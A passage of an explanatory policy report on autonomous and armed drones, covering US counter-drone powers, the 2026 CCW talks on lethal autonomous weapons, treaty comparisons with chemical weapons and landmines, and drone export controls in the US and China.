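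The SAFER SKIES provisions address part of this objection. Agencies may intercept a drone's communications only as far as necessary, and must normally delete the records within 180 days. Officers may not treat activity protected by the First Amendment, such as filming a protest, as evidence of a threat. But the deletion rule has exceptions for investigations, lawsuits and continuing security operations, and it does not cover the street cameras or phone tracking that McKenna also objects to. The interim rule also forbids using the powers "solely" to interfere with protected activity, so it is arguable whether police may stop a journalist's drone if they also claim a safety reason.

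The Attorney General's first report to Congress, due by 18 December 2026, should provide better evidence about these risks. It must list where and why local agencies stopped drones, which methods they used and any aviation safety incidents that resulted. Part of the report may be classified, but the public part should let readers compare the benefits of the new powers with the harm they cause.

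## The talks on an autonomous weapons treaty

A treaty could limit which weapons governments make, sell and use, whereas counter-drone systems act only after a weapon has been launched. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to write an "instrument", an international text that may or may not be binding.

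### Why one state can block a text

The CCW is a framework convention with 128 parties. Its five protocols set rules on particular weapons, such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. Supporters of a new protocol often cite the one on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995, before any army had used the weapons. That protocol had 111 parties by May 2026, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). But far more armies want autonomous drones than wanted blinding lasers.

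The parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal that the other 127 support. It can also wait out the talks, which lapse if the parties cannot agree on a new mandate, so the majority has to choose between a weaker text and no text.

A state may have reason to block a protocol even though it could decline to join it. Once adopted, a protocol can affect states that haven't joined by turning opinion against a weapon and by stopping allies and suppliers that have joined from helping to make it.

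Consensus can also help keep the major military powers in the talks. All of them are members of the CCW, according to the Dutch government's briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, and they might leave a forum that could outvote them. Japan's government argued in 2024 that rules on autonomous weapons would be effective only if the countries with the most advanced technology took part.

### From expert meetings to a draft

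In 2013 the parties asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts. Informal meetings followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and Russell spoke at the second. At the end of 2016 the Fifth Review Conference set up the present group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

The group made slow progress. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* describes an earlier round in which Russia and the United States objected to making human control a central issue. In 2021, the Sixth Review Conference approved only ten days of meetings for the following year. The group's mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", wording that Stop Killer Robots called ambiguous.

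Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. In December 2023 the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. It asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, which he published in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). A second resolution passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and led to consultations in New York. These resolutions are not binding, but they make it harder for opponents to present the demand for rules as a minority view.

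In November 2023 the CCW parties also gave the expert group its first three-year mandate, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The parties hoped the group would finish before the end of 2025, but it needed all three years.

In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 states had taken that position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after it had been significantly watered down, according to Human Rights Watch.

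On 29 October the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW parties to begin negotiations. The United States, which had supported the 2023 resolution, voted against, as did Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus. China abstained.

### The November 2026 decision

Governments arrived at the Seventh Review Conference with incompatible plans. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, proposed a compromise that allowed two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States wanted a non-binding document and much more time.

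| Proposal or decision | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | Draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The conference opened on 16 November and ended at about 4.30 am on Saturday 21 November. According to 日本時事新聞, the final document says the expert group will write an instrument by consensus, without prejudging its nature. The instrument is to specify which principles and requirements of the laws of war apply to lethal autonomous weapons, and how states should put them into practice. The group must also consider whether those laws need further development, and recommend what legal form the instrument should take.

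The parties therefore did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, but they did not rule one out. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) repeats a Politico report that the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. The report is misleading, because the recommendation must cover whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol.

The conference president, Julien Thöni, said that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and had settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The change may make little practical difference, since diplomats who must agree on every line will bargain over it under either word. The text's undecided legal status matters more. Opponents of a protocol can object while the experts write the text, when they recommend its legal form, and when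 the parties decide whether to adopt it.

The new mandate still goes further than those of 2021 and 2023. The group has moved from discussing "possible measures" to listing elements and now to writing the instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it less favourably, according to KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The group next meets from 1 to 5 March 2027.

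### Russia's part and America's

News reports agree that Russia and the United States both opposed a mandate for a binding treaty, but differ on which did more to prevent it. An AFP report in Geo News, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), describes an outcome "weakened by opposition from Russia". A Swissinfo report that Ziegler (2026) reproduces in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* singles out American opposition. Løvold, writing for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, blames both countries in his headline.

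The final document does not identify the states that objected, so it cannot settle the question. It does confirm that during the week the parties failed to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, and could not formally review how the convention was working.

The evidence suggests that Russia used procedure to obstruct the talks. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported at the time that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, in a dispute over the rights of observers. According to Politico, as relayed by Stanciuc, Russia kept out observers, including the European Union, and the other delegations continued the talks informally to get around its veto.

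Løvold gives the most detailed account of the last night. Supporters of a treaty first gave up on a "protocol" and accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. By about two in the morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both were gone from the text. The meeting was held in private and Løvold takes a side in the argument, but Thöni's remark about the disputed word supports part of his account.

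In a working paper dated 4 November, the United States argued that a non-binding document would be best and asked for a five-year mandate. The paper shows that it did not want a binding protocol, but not that it would have opposed one if no other country had. Løvold concluded that Russia and the United States both got what they had sought. That fits Russia better, because the adopted mandate is three years shorter than the United States proposed and leaves a binding protocol possible.

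Other governments could also let Russia take the blame. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey had resisted binding rules as well. France wanted a hybrid document, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. This evidence suggests that Russia forced the final changes of wording, but that American opposition and the reluctance of several allies made a protocol unlikely even without those changes.

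Support for binding rules was nonetheless broad. Midway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). According to Jurist, a legal news service, that count includes states that were only open to negotiating one.

### What each side wants

The most specific proposal, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and restrict all others. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users of autonomous weapons probably will not know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where.

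The ICRC objects to autonomous weapons that target people, even if the weapons are predictable. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, told NPR in *Killer robots* (2026) that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is "not something that you can fix with better technology". This matters for mass killing because a drone that reliably found the person in a photograph would be quite predictable. A ban on unpredictable weapons might not cover it, but a ban on targeting people would.

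The seven states disagreed with others mainly about timing. They thought governments should settle the remaining disputes during negotiations instead of repeating the same discussions first. Their critics could reply that negotiators who have not agreed on what to ban will reach the same deadlock in negotiations. That would probably happen under a consensus rule, but a deadline and a promised protocol would at least make delay more visible.

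The United States argued in its November paper that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits on autonomous weapons. It said autonomous functions, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians. It also argued that governments can revise a non-binding document as technology changes, and apply it without waiting for ratification. The State Department had told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" for binding negotiations, because governments still disagreed on basic issues. Russia likewise maintains that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests.

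The two governments are right that a drone massacre of civilians would be a crime even without a new treaty. However, the laws of war mostly govern how armies use weapons, and they leave a government free to build and sell most weapons that have some lawful use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, banned the use of chemical weapons in war but allowed countries to keep making them, and several built enormous stockpiles. Production and possession were not banned until the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Russell's scaling argument depends on the supply of weapons, which a ban on use alone does not reduce.

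### What the draft says about attacks on people

The draft has no separate rule for attacks on people. The December 2025 version described a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" and did not distinguish between human targets and objects. The elements the experts adopted in September 2026 also do not ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The ICRC lists such a ban among the matters a protocol still has to address.

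The closest provision in the September elements is that states should appropriately restrict the types of target and the duration, geographical area and scale of an operation. States should also keep the weapons under a responsible human command and, where feasible, be able to switch off or disable them. They should guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine too readily, and responsibility for an attack cannot pass to a machine.

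These measures would help an army that is trying to obey the law. For example, it could limit an autonomous weapon to military vehicles in an area that civilians have left. But a government that intended to kill civilians could obey the limits on time and place while choosing an unlawful target. Only the existing rules against attacking civilians would prohibit the attack, and the government would already have decided to break them.

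The ICRC complained in a working paper that the experts had failed to agree on what to prohibit or restrict, and had done little more than confirm general principles of humanitarian law. The final text did not include a ban on unpredictable systems, despite wide support for one. Shortly before the text was adopted, Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged delegates to keep provisions on making the weapons predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It also wanted the word "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control", presumably to prevent claims that control by software was enough.

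Adding the ICRC's ban on targeting people would make the text address the danger shown in *Slaughterbots* much more directly. The ban would also be simpler to state than a rule about how much human control is enough. But it would leave difficult cases, since a weapon that attacks trucks also kills their drivers. An army that may lawfully perfect autonomous attacks on vehicles will also learn much that is relevant to attacking people. The ban would not cover systems like Israel's Lavender, in which a person approves each target.

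### Would a ban restrain terrorists?

Scharre objected that a ban would not stop terrorists from making crude autonomous weapons, and Russell replied that it would prevent the industrial production that makes large numbers possible. Some campaigners' statements strengthen Scharre's objection. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that some autonomous weapons are easy for individuals and criminal groups to buy "or even to create". If people can easily make these weapons themselves, a treaty between governments will do little to stop them. Her remark supports a ban only to the extent that the weapons people can buy are better or more numerous than those they can make.

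A treaty can reach non-state groups indirectly, by requiring its members to pass criminal laws that apply to people under their authority. The conventions on chemical weapons and landmines both do this, and a protocol on autonomous weapons could too. Police could then act against someone for building or buying a banned weapon, without waiting for an attack. Many countries already outlaw bombs and terrorist plots, so the new offence would be most useful where a buyer's intentions were hard to prove.

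A protocol's more important indirect effect would be on supply. If governments never produced anti-personnel autonomous weapons, they could not pass them to groups they already arm, such as the Houthis, or lose them to thieves. But a protocol would bind only the governments that joined it, and a government that already breaks arms embargoes might break a protocol too.

### Chemical weapons and landmines

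The history of chemical weapons partly supports Russell. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, and in 2023 international inspectors confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile. Terrorists have kept seeking chemical weapons, but rarely with great success. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and a purpose-built plant, but its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed just over a dozen people. Islamic State later used chlorine and mustard agent in Iraq and Syria, but killed far fewer people with them than people had feared.

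It is hard to tell how much of this the treaty achieved. The Tokyo attack took place two years before the convention came into force, so Aum's problems show that chemical weapons are difficult to make even without a treaty. Chlorine has so many civilian uses that no treaty could take it off the market. Syria joined in 2013, but international investigators later found that it had gone on using chemical weapons against its own people. A treaty may reduce the number of governments that have a weapon without stopping those most willing to use it on civilians.

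Landmines are a closer comparison, since they are cheap, simple and go off without a further human decision. Under the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, member states have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in mines has almost ended. Armed groups responded by making their own. Islamic State produced improvised mines in very large numbers while it held cities in Iraq, an important exception to the idea that only governments and licensed companies can manufacture on a large scale. However, it needed territory to do this, which a cell hiding from the police does not have.

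Improvised mines suggest that a ban on autonomous weapons would work less well as the technology became easier to copy. Chemical weapons are still hard to make decades after their invention, but if software that could find and attack people became as common as other computer programs, a ban on finished weapons would restrain small groups much less. Russell's argument is strongest while such weapons are still hard to produce, and that is also the best reason not to wait until 2028 or later.

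Neither treaty guarantees that members will keep their promises when they feel threatened. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because of the danger from Russia. Countries in that position would face at least as much pressure to keep autonomous weapons, which they might see as a way for a small army to resist a large one.

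### Checking compliance

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent inspectorate. Members declare their relevant factories and chemicals, inspectors visit sites and take samples, and one member can demand a short-notice inspection of another. The Mine Ban Treaty has a lighter system, which relies mainly on members' annual reports about their stocks and on outside researchers. This is workable partly because mines are easy to recognise.

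An autonomous weapon may differ from a piloted one only in its software, so inspectors would learn little about how drones choose targets by counting them in a warehouse. Governments would be very reluctant to let foreigners read military code, and even if they agreed, an update could change the weapon after the inspectors had left.

The most serious problem for Russell's reply to Scharre is that piloted drones can be converted into autonomous weapons. A ban on making autonomous weapons would not stop Russia and Ukraine from producing piloted drones by the million. A country could comply for years and then quickly convert much of its stock if it had reliable software ready. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles a similar problem by tracking quantities of certain chemicals and judging others by their purpose, but a drone factory's ordinary products are far closer to the banned weapon than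 most chemical plants' products are to chemical weapons.

Some things would be easier to check than code. A large force needs training, exercises and instructions that many people see, and any of those people might report a violation. Manufacturers could keep records of large orders, as Russell suggested. Armies could also record who authorised each attack and what limits were set, which would help investigators if a government agreed to hand over the records. Without such records, outsiders could establish little about the disputed attack in Libya.

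A treaty can be worth having without reliable verification. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and its members appear to have complied, but they had little reason to cheat. Autonomous weapons could decide a battle, so a government that suspected its enemy of cheating would be strongly tempted to cheat too.

### Negotiating somewhere else

After the November result, Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons would have to act outside the CCW. States have done this before with landmines. In 1996 the CCW parties could agree only on tighter rules, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a total ban, which they completed the next year. Another group of states banned cluster munitions the same way in 2008. The General Assembly could also launch negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

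There is also a route within the convention, since Article 8 lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol and invite every state (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). By August 2026, 66 parties had accepted the draft elements as a basis for negotiations, one more than the 65 needed for a majority. But some of those governments may be willing to negotiate on a text without wanting to force a conference on Russia and the United States. Article 8 also requires states to adopt new protocols in the same manner as the original convention, so opponents could argue that consensus would still apply.

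The resolution that 163 countries voted for in October asked the CCW to negotiate. That is much easier to support than a separate process, so the vote does not show that they would join one. Some of those governments, like Japan's, may prefer weak rules that include the major powers to strong rules that don't.

A treaty without Russia, the United States, China or Israel would not cover much of the world's work on autonomous weapons. It could still bind dozens of countries that buy weapons or supply parts, and shrink the market for anti-personnel systems. After the landmine treaty, even governments that refused to join came under pressure to stop exporting mines. But in 2024 the United States, which had not joined, sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, a member of the treaty.

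A narrow agreement might be the most valuable one for a government worried about the mass killing of civilians. States could ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons and their transfer, and leave disputes about tanks, aircraft and submarines to the CCW. Russell described a similar limited treaty in 2017. Armies that want to use autonomous drones against infantry would still object, but this ban would interfere with fewer of their other plans than a broader one would.

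### UN guidance on terrorists' drones

The UN has guidance on terrorists' use of drones that is separate from the Geneva talks. In 2017 the Security Council adopted resolution 2370, which called on governments to keep weapons from terrorists and condemned the flow of drones and their components to Islamic State and al-Qaeda. The Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee followed it in December 2023 with the non-binding Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles, which advise governments on preventing, detecting and disrupting terrorist use of drones.

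This guidance covers piloted drones as well as autonomous ones, so it applies to the weapons that armed groups already use. It also treats the matter as one for police, regulators and industry, who are more likely than arms inspectors to come across a small plot. But governments can ignore the guidance, and those with few trained officers may be unable to follow it.

The Security Council has gone further for weapons of mass destruction. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every country to ban non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or drones meant to deliver them. It does not cover drones with conventional explosives. The Council could impose a similar duty for anti-personnel autonomous weapons without a treaty, but Russia and the United States each have a veto there too. They might accept such a duty more readily than a treaty, since it would restrict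 non-state groups and not their own armies.

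## Export controls on drones, parts and software

While the treaty talks continue, governments can restrict drone exports under existing laws. Officials designed the oldest limits for missiles and large aircraft, so most small drones fall outside them. Newer rules cover more small drones, but in 2026 the United States relaxed its controls on civilian drones, and China relaxed some of its own controls while tightening others.

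### How an export control works

A government publishes a list of goods, software and technology that companies may not freely send abroad. Most entries have a threshold, such as a minimum range or flight time, so that they cover only the products that worry the government. Exporting a product that meets the threshold may require a licence, depending on the destination. Officials consider who the buyer is, how the buyer plans to use the product and whether it might end up with somebody else. They can refuse the licence or attach conditions, such as a promise not to resell. Some governments later check whether the buyer has kept that promise.

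Many countries also have "catch-all" rules, which require a licence for an unlisted product if the government has warned the exporter that the buyer may misuse it.

In the United States, the State Department licenses exports of weapons on the Munitions List. The Commerce Department handles dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Most small drones are dual-use, including models that people use both to film weddings and to drop explosives.

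Export controls apply when something crosses a border or passes to a foreigner. They do not affect an attacker who buys a drone in his own country, so they were unlikely to stop a plot like the one alleged against the White House event. They matter more for governments and armed groups that need large supplies from abroad.

### Limits written for missiles

The United States and six other countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles and drones that could deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The voluntary arrangement now has 35 members. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) explains that members should almost always refuse to export a drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. They have more freedom to export drones that can fly 300 kilometres only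 with a lighter load.

The 500-kilogram limit is roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, which was the danger the founders had in mind. But a small drone can kill a person without coming near either limit. The Russian pilots who attacked civilians in Kherson flew their drones from just across a river.

The limits also apply to each aircraft separately, so an order of small drones does not exceed them however many it includes, although Russell argues that the number of weapons is what makes them dangerous. The MTCR's catch-all rule covers only items that might help to deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, so a government that suspected a buyer of planning to attack civilians with ordinary explosives would need some other legal ground to refuse the sale.

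The Wassenaar Arrangement, a similar voluntary group of 42 countries, covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods. Its limits are much closer to what ordinary drones can do. They cover drones designed to fly out of the operator's sight if they can stay up for an hour, or for half an hour if they can also cope with strong wind. The United States used the same limits in its own export rules until 2026. Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that these limits covered most drones on the market.

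A separate Wassenaar list covers drones specially designed for military use, whatever their size. The gap is therefore mainly in civilian drones that someone later arms, especially those with short flight times. Closing it through Wassenaar would be difficult because the group decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block changes. China, where most small drones are made, is also not a member.

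### The American reinterpretation of 2025

The United States has twice loosened its interpretation of the MTCR for large military drones. In 2020 the first Trump administration decided to treat some drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as part of the less restricted category, and the Biden administration kept that policy. On 15 September 2025, the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025) reported that the change made the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 drones to Saudi Arabia possible. It would also help the United Arab Emirates and Eastern European countries that had struggled to buy advanced American models.

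Supporters of looser rules argue that foreign manufacturers have been taking customers from American ones. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, by analysts at the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the 2025 change modest and argues for more radical reform. It describes the spread of American drones and missiles to chosen partners as "part of the solution". Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that weakening the rules for drones could help justify weakening them for ballistic and cruise missiles. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, the State Department said its reviews would still guard against the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

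The MQ-9 is a large aircraft with a remote crew, so its sale has little direct bearing on *Slaughterbots*, but it matters who receives such weapons and whether they pass any on. Networks linked to the United Arab Emirates have supplied drones to Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, according to the reporting described earlier, though the Emirati government denies arming the group. The Congressional Research Service notes that press and expert reports also name the Emirates as an exporter of the largest class of drones. In 2018 an Emirati representative told the service that the country did not export such drones and so did not need a policy on exporting them. Buyers of American weapons must promise not to transfer them without permission, but that promise does not cover drones they buy elsewhere.

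### How American law treats swarms

Category VIII of the Code of Federal Regulations' *The United States Munitions List*, which deals with aircraft, specifically controls swarming. As of July 2026, paragraph (h)(12) covers drone flight control and management systems "with swarming capability". It defines these as systems for drones that interact without human input to avoid collisions and fly in formation, and that can adapt in real time to changes around them or, if armed, "coordinate targeting". The paragraph sets no minimum size, flight time or number of drones. Companies also need permission to export technical data directly related to these systems.

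This legal definition is stricter than Kallenborn's but looser than Bates and Quick's, because it does not rule out a leader or a central controller. A typical drone light show seems to fall outside it. When one person directs 100 drones, whether they meet the definition presumably depends on how much the drones coordinate with each other.

Armed autonomous drones that never communicate would still need a licence, because Category VIII separately covers any aircraft that is armed or specially designed to deliver munitions. The list therefore covers a finished version of the weapon in the film. Category VIII has no entry for software that recognises people, which companies develop and sell for many civilian purposes.

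In January 2025 the State Department published revisions to the list in its *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025). The department's explanation of the aircraft changes concerns advanced military aircraft, including two large American drones whose specially designed parts it wanted to keep under control, and does not mention swarming. The revisions also added some large uncrewed underwater vessels. In a final version that August, the department said it set a minimum weight of 3,000 pounds for one group of these vessels because it judged that smaller ones could not carry significant weapons. That reasoning may be sound for underwater vessels, but it would be badly wrong for aerial drones.

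The State Department also received a request to add improvised explosive devices to the list. It refused because people make them from whatever is available and other laws already regulate their manufacture and use. The same reasoning applies to a civilian drone that an attacker has armed at home. Licensing officials have no exporter to question, so the police have to prevent the attack.

### Easier exports of civilian drones

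Commerce Department rules cover drones that are not weapons. In June 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Unleashing American Drone Dominance", directing the department to make it easier to export American civilian drones to foreign partners. The resulting interim rule took effect on 20 January 2026 and let companies export commercial drones that fly for less than an hour to most Wassenaar members without a licence. It also let them export some long-range cargo and crop-spraying drones to close allies without individual licences, provided the drones could not carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

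The department justified the change for short-flight drones by citing "broad foreign availability". It argued that technology that once gave armies an advantage had become cheap and common, and that export controls had not kept up. It also said that a strong American drone industry would benefit national security.

In August, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the part of the Commerce Department that runs these controls, went much further with a final rule that raised the main limit from 30 minutes of flight to three hours and dropped the wind test. Companies can now export many civilian drones below that limit to most countries without a licence. The exceptions include Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Drones with certain sensitive sensors or navigation equipment remain under tighter control regardless of flight time, since a buyer might want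 the equipment more than the drone.

Foreign availability was again the main argument. Fox (2026), in *BIS Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports*, explains that the old limits were ineffective because comparable drones were on sale worldwide. The law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* (2026) adds that licence requirements might have driven foreign partners to America's competitors.

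The August rule also made checks for military users stricter. The main drone entry had not covered some drones because they fell below its thresholds. The new version has no minimum flight time and includes any drone designed to fly beyond its operator's sight. Wilson Sonsini says companies must now take extra care that such drones do not go to military users in six countries, including China, Venezuela and Burma. This is a better approach to small drones than a flight-time limit, because the danger depends much more on who the buyer is. But the check is meant to identify military users. Other American rules prohibit sales to known terrorists, but those rules help only when officials have already identified the buyer.

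The argument from foreign availability is strong for one country acting alone. If American companies cannot sell a drone that Chinese companies sell everywhere, the buyer simply gets it from China. The Commerce Department expected its January changes to reduce licence applications by only 30 a year, which suggests that the old limits were not holding back a large volume of American exports. (The estimate leaves out companies that never applied because of the paperwork.)

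The argument is much weaker against controls that the main producers adopt together. Each government can cite the other's exports as a reason to relax its own rules, and if both do, there will be fewer controls than either might have accepted in an agreement.

### China's measures of 2026

China's rules matter more than America's for the supply of small drones. AFP's *China tightens export controls on dual-use drones* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DJI has more than two-thirds of the world market.

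On 5 August 2026, China's commerce ministry announced strict case-by-case reviews for exports of listed drones, key components and related technology to the United States. *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that these exports also lost access to quicker licensing. The ministry cited national security and its duty to prevent proliferation, but AFP describes the measure as a response to American trade sanctions. AFP's account explains the timing more convincingly, and fear of terrorism would not explain why China singled out the United States.

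Broader revisions followed on 19 October and took effect on 18 November. The items that need a licence include autopilots specially designed for drones, certain engines, and some technology for developing, producing or using drones, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). The rules cover any drone that can fly beyond its operator's sight for at least three hours. Drones that fly for between 30 minutes and three hours and can cope with strong wind qualify for a simpler procedure, in which the exporter files information before each shipment and receives a certificate (Chen, *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, 2026).

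China's October revisions increased control over some items and simplified exports of drones that have become common in farming and inspection. AFP described the revisions as a tightening, while Chinese state media used the word "optimize", and both descriptions are partly accurate.

One entry covers certain radio equipment that lets a single ground station control more than ten aircraft, if the equipment is specially designed for drones that the rules already cover. It comes unusually close to Russell's concern about labour because, unlike most other limits, it is based on the number of drones a station can control rather than on what each drone can do. The simpler procedure may also be useful, because a certificate for every shipment gives officials a record of how many drones a buyer is receiving.

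| Rule | Main limit for a complete drone | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| MTCR, stricter category | Carries 500 kg for 300 km | Members should almost always refuse |
| MTCR, less strict category | Flies 300 km with any load | Members have more freedom to approve |
| US Commerce Department, from August 2026 | Flies for three hours | Licence needed for all but three countries |
| China, from November 2026 | Flies for three hours | Licence needed; simpler procedure for some drones below the limit |

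China also published a draft list of 23 controlled AI technologies on 16 October, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or research papers. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export. The list is not specific to drones, and the exemption means it would not restrict software that anyone can already download.

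### Misuse and trade rivalry

Governments usually have more than one reason for an export rule, and the importance of each reason varies from rule to rule. The main purpose of the MTCR's limits and the American control on swarming is to keep dangerous military technology from others. The checks on military buyers that the Commerce Department kept when it relaxed its other rules have the same main purpose.

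The American changes of 2026 were mostly meant to help industry, as the title of Trump's order suggests. On the day the August rule took effect, Trump announced tariffs of up to 100 per cent on imported drones and components. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026) treats the two measures as parts of one policy to make American drone companies more competitive. The 2025 reinterpretation of the MTCR also served to win sales, although its supporters saw a military benefit in arming partners too.

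China's October revisions are harder to classify. The commerce ministry said they showed its "firm opposition to the illicit use of drones for non-peaceful purposes". The rules apply to exports generally, and their technical limits are consistent with that aim. But the Chinese government gains influence over foreign manufacturers that depend on Chinese parts, and it had used drone exports against the United States ten weeks earlier.

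A rule that began as a trade measure can still keep drones from a dangerous buyer, but a government may give it up in a trade deal without considering whether the security risk has changed.

### Western parts in Russian drones

The best-known evidence that parts get past export controls comes from weapons Russia has used in Ukraine. *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), a RUSI report, examined 27 Russian weapons and military systems, including drones, and identified at least 450 kinds of foreign component. Most were from American companies, and at least 80 kinds were under American export controls.

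Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined Iranian drones that Russia used in Ukraine in 2022. American companies had made 82 per cent of the components it documented, even though the United States had restricted almost all trade with Iran for decades.

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said in October 2025 that the drones and missiles Russia used in a single night's attack contained more than 100,000 foreign components. That total shows that Russian production still depends heavily on other countries, but it is a poor measure of how well export controls work because it includes both restricted and unrestricted components.

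The RUSI findings also need careful reading, because most of the types of component its researchers found were not under American controls, and some may have reached Russia before governments tightened their rules in 2022. Wreckage contains only the components that got through, so it proves that some shipments evade the controls but can't show how many the controls stopped.

Russia's total output is a better test of the controls, and it is not encouraging. Putin said that Russian forces received about 140,000 drones in 2023, less than a tenth of the total he gave for 2024. Even if he exaggerated, drone production grew enormously while Russia was under some of the most extensive export controls Western governments have ever imposed.

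### Higher costs and smaller quantities

Even when export controls don't stop every shipment, they can make components more expensive, delay deliveries and force manufacturers to accept inferior substitutes. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that the prices of export-controlled goods that China sold to Russia rose by 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for similar goods sold elsewhere.

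Export controls raise the price of a finished drone by less than they raise the price of its controlled components. If those components made up a fifth of the drone's cost, an 87 per cent increase in their price would add about 17 per cent to the total. A government fighting a war will usually pay that. The increase applies to every drone, so controls cost the largest buyers the most, but those buyers are governments, which are also best able to afford it.

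A non-state group that wanted a large force would be in a worse position because it would have less money, and big orders would create more records and involve more people who might report it. Licensing officials may notice an unusually large order from an unknown company, but they are much less likely to notice a few drones among the huge number people buy legally. This supports Russell's view that controls on quantity can work even when small purchases continue.

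The case for export controls is strongest for complete military weapons, because they come from a limited number of manufacturers that depend on governments for contracts and licences. If autonomous anti-personnel drones become standard military equipment, export rules could help keep them from most private buyers. But a government's own licensing rules do not stop it from arming a non-state group, as Iran has armed the Houthis.

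### What export controls cannot reach

Scharre's doubts are most persuasive for small numbers of crude weapons. Farmers, photographers and hobbyists use so many civilian drones that no government is likely to license every sale, and a rule strict enough to stop one determined attacker would affect a great many ordinary buyers. The American and Chinese governments have both decided that common civilian drones need less scrutiny than before.

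Published software is even harder to control. American export rules generally exclude software and technical information that are already public, as does China's draft on AI. Governments have good reasons for this exclusion, since researchers need to publish their work and most of it is harmless. The United States tried to control encryption software as a munition in the 1990s but dropped most of those restrictions by 2000, after the software had spread and programmers had challenged the rules in court as limits on free speech.

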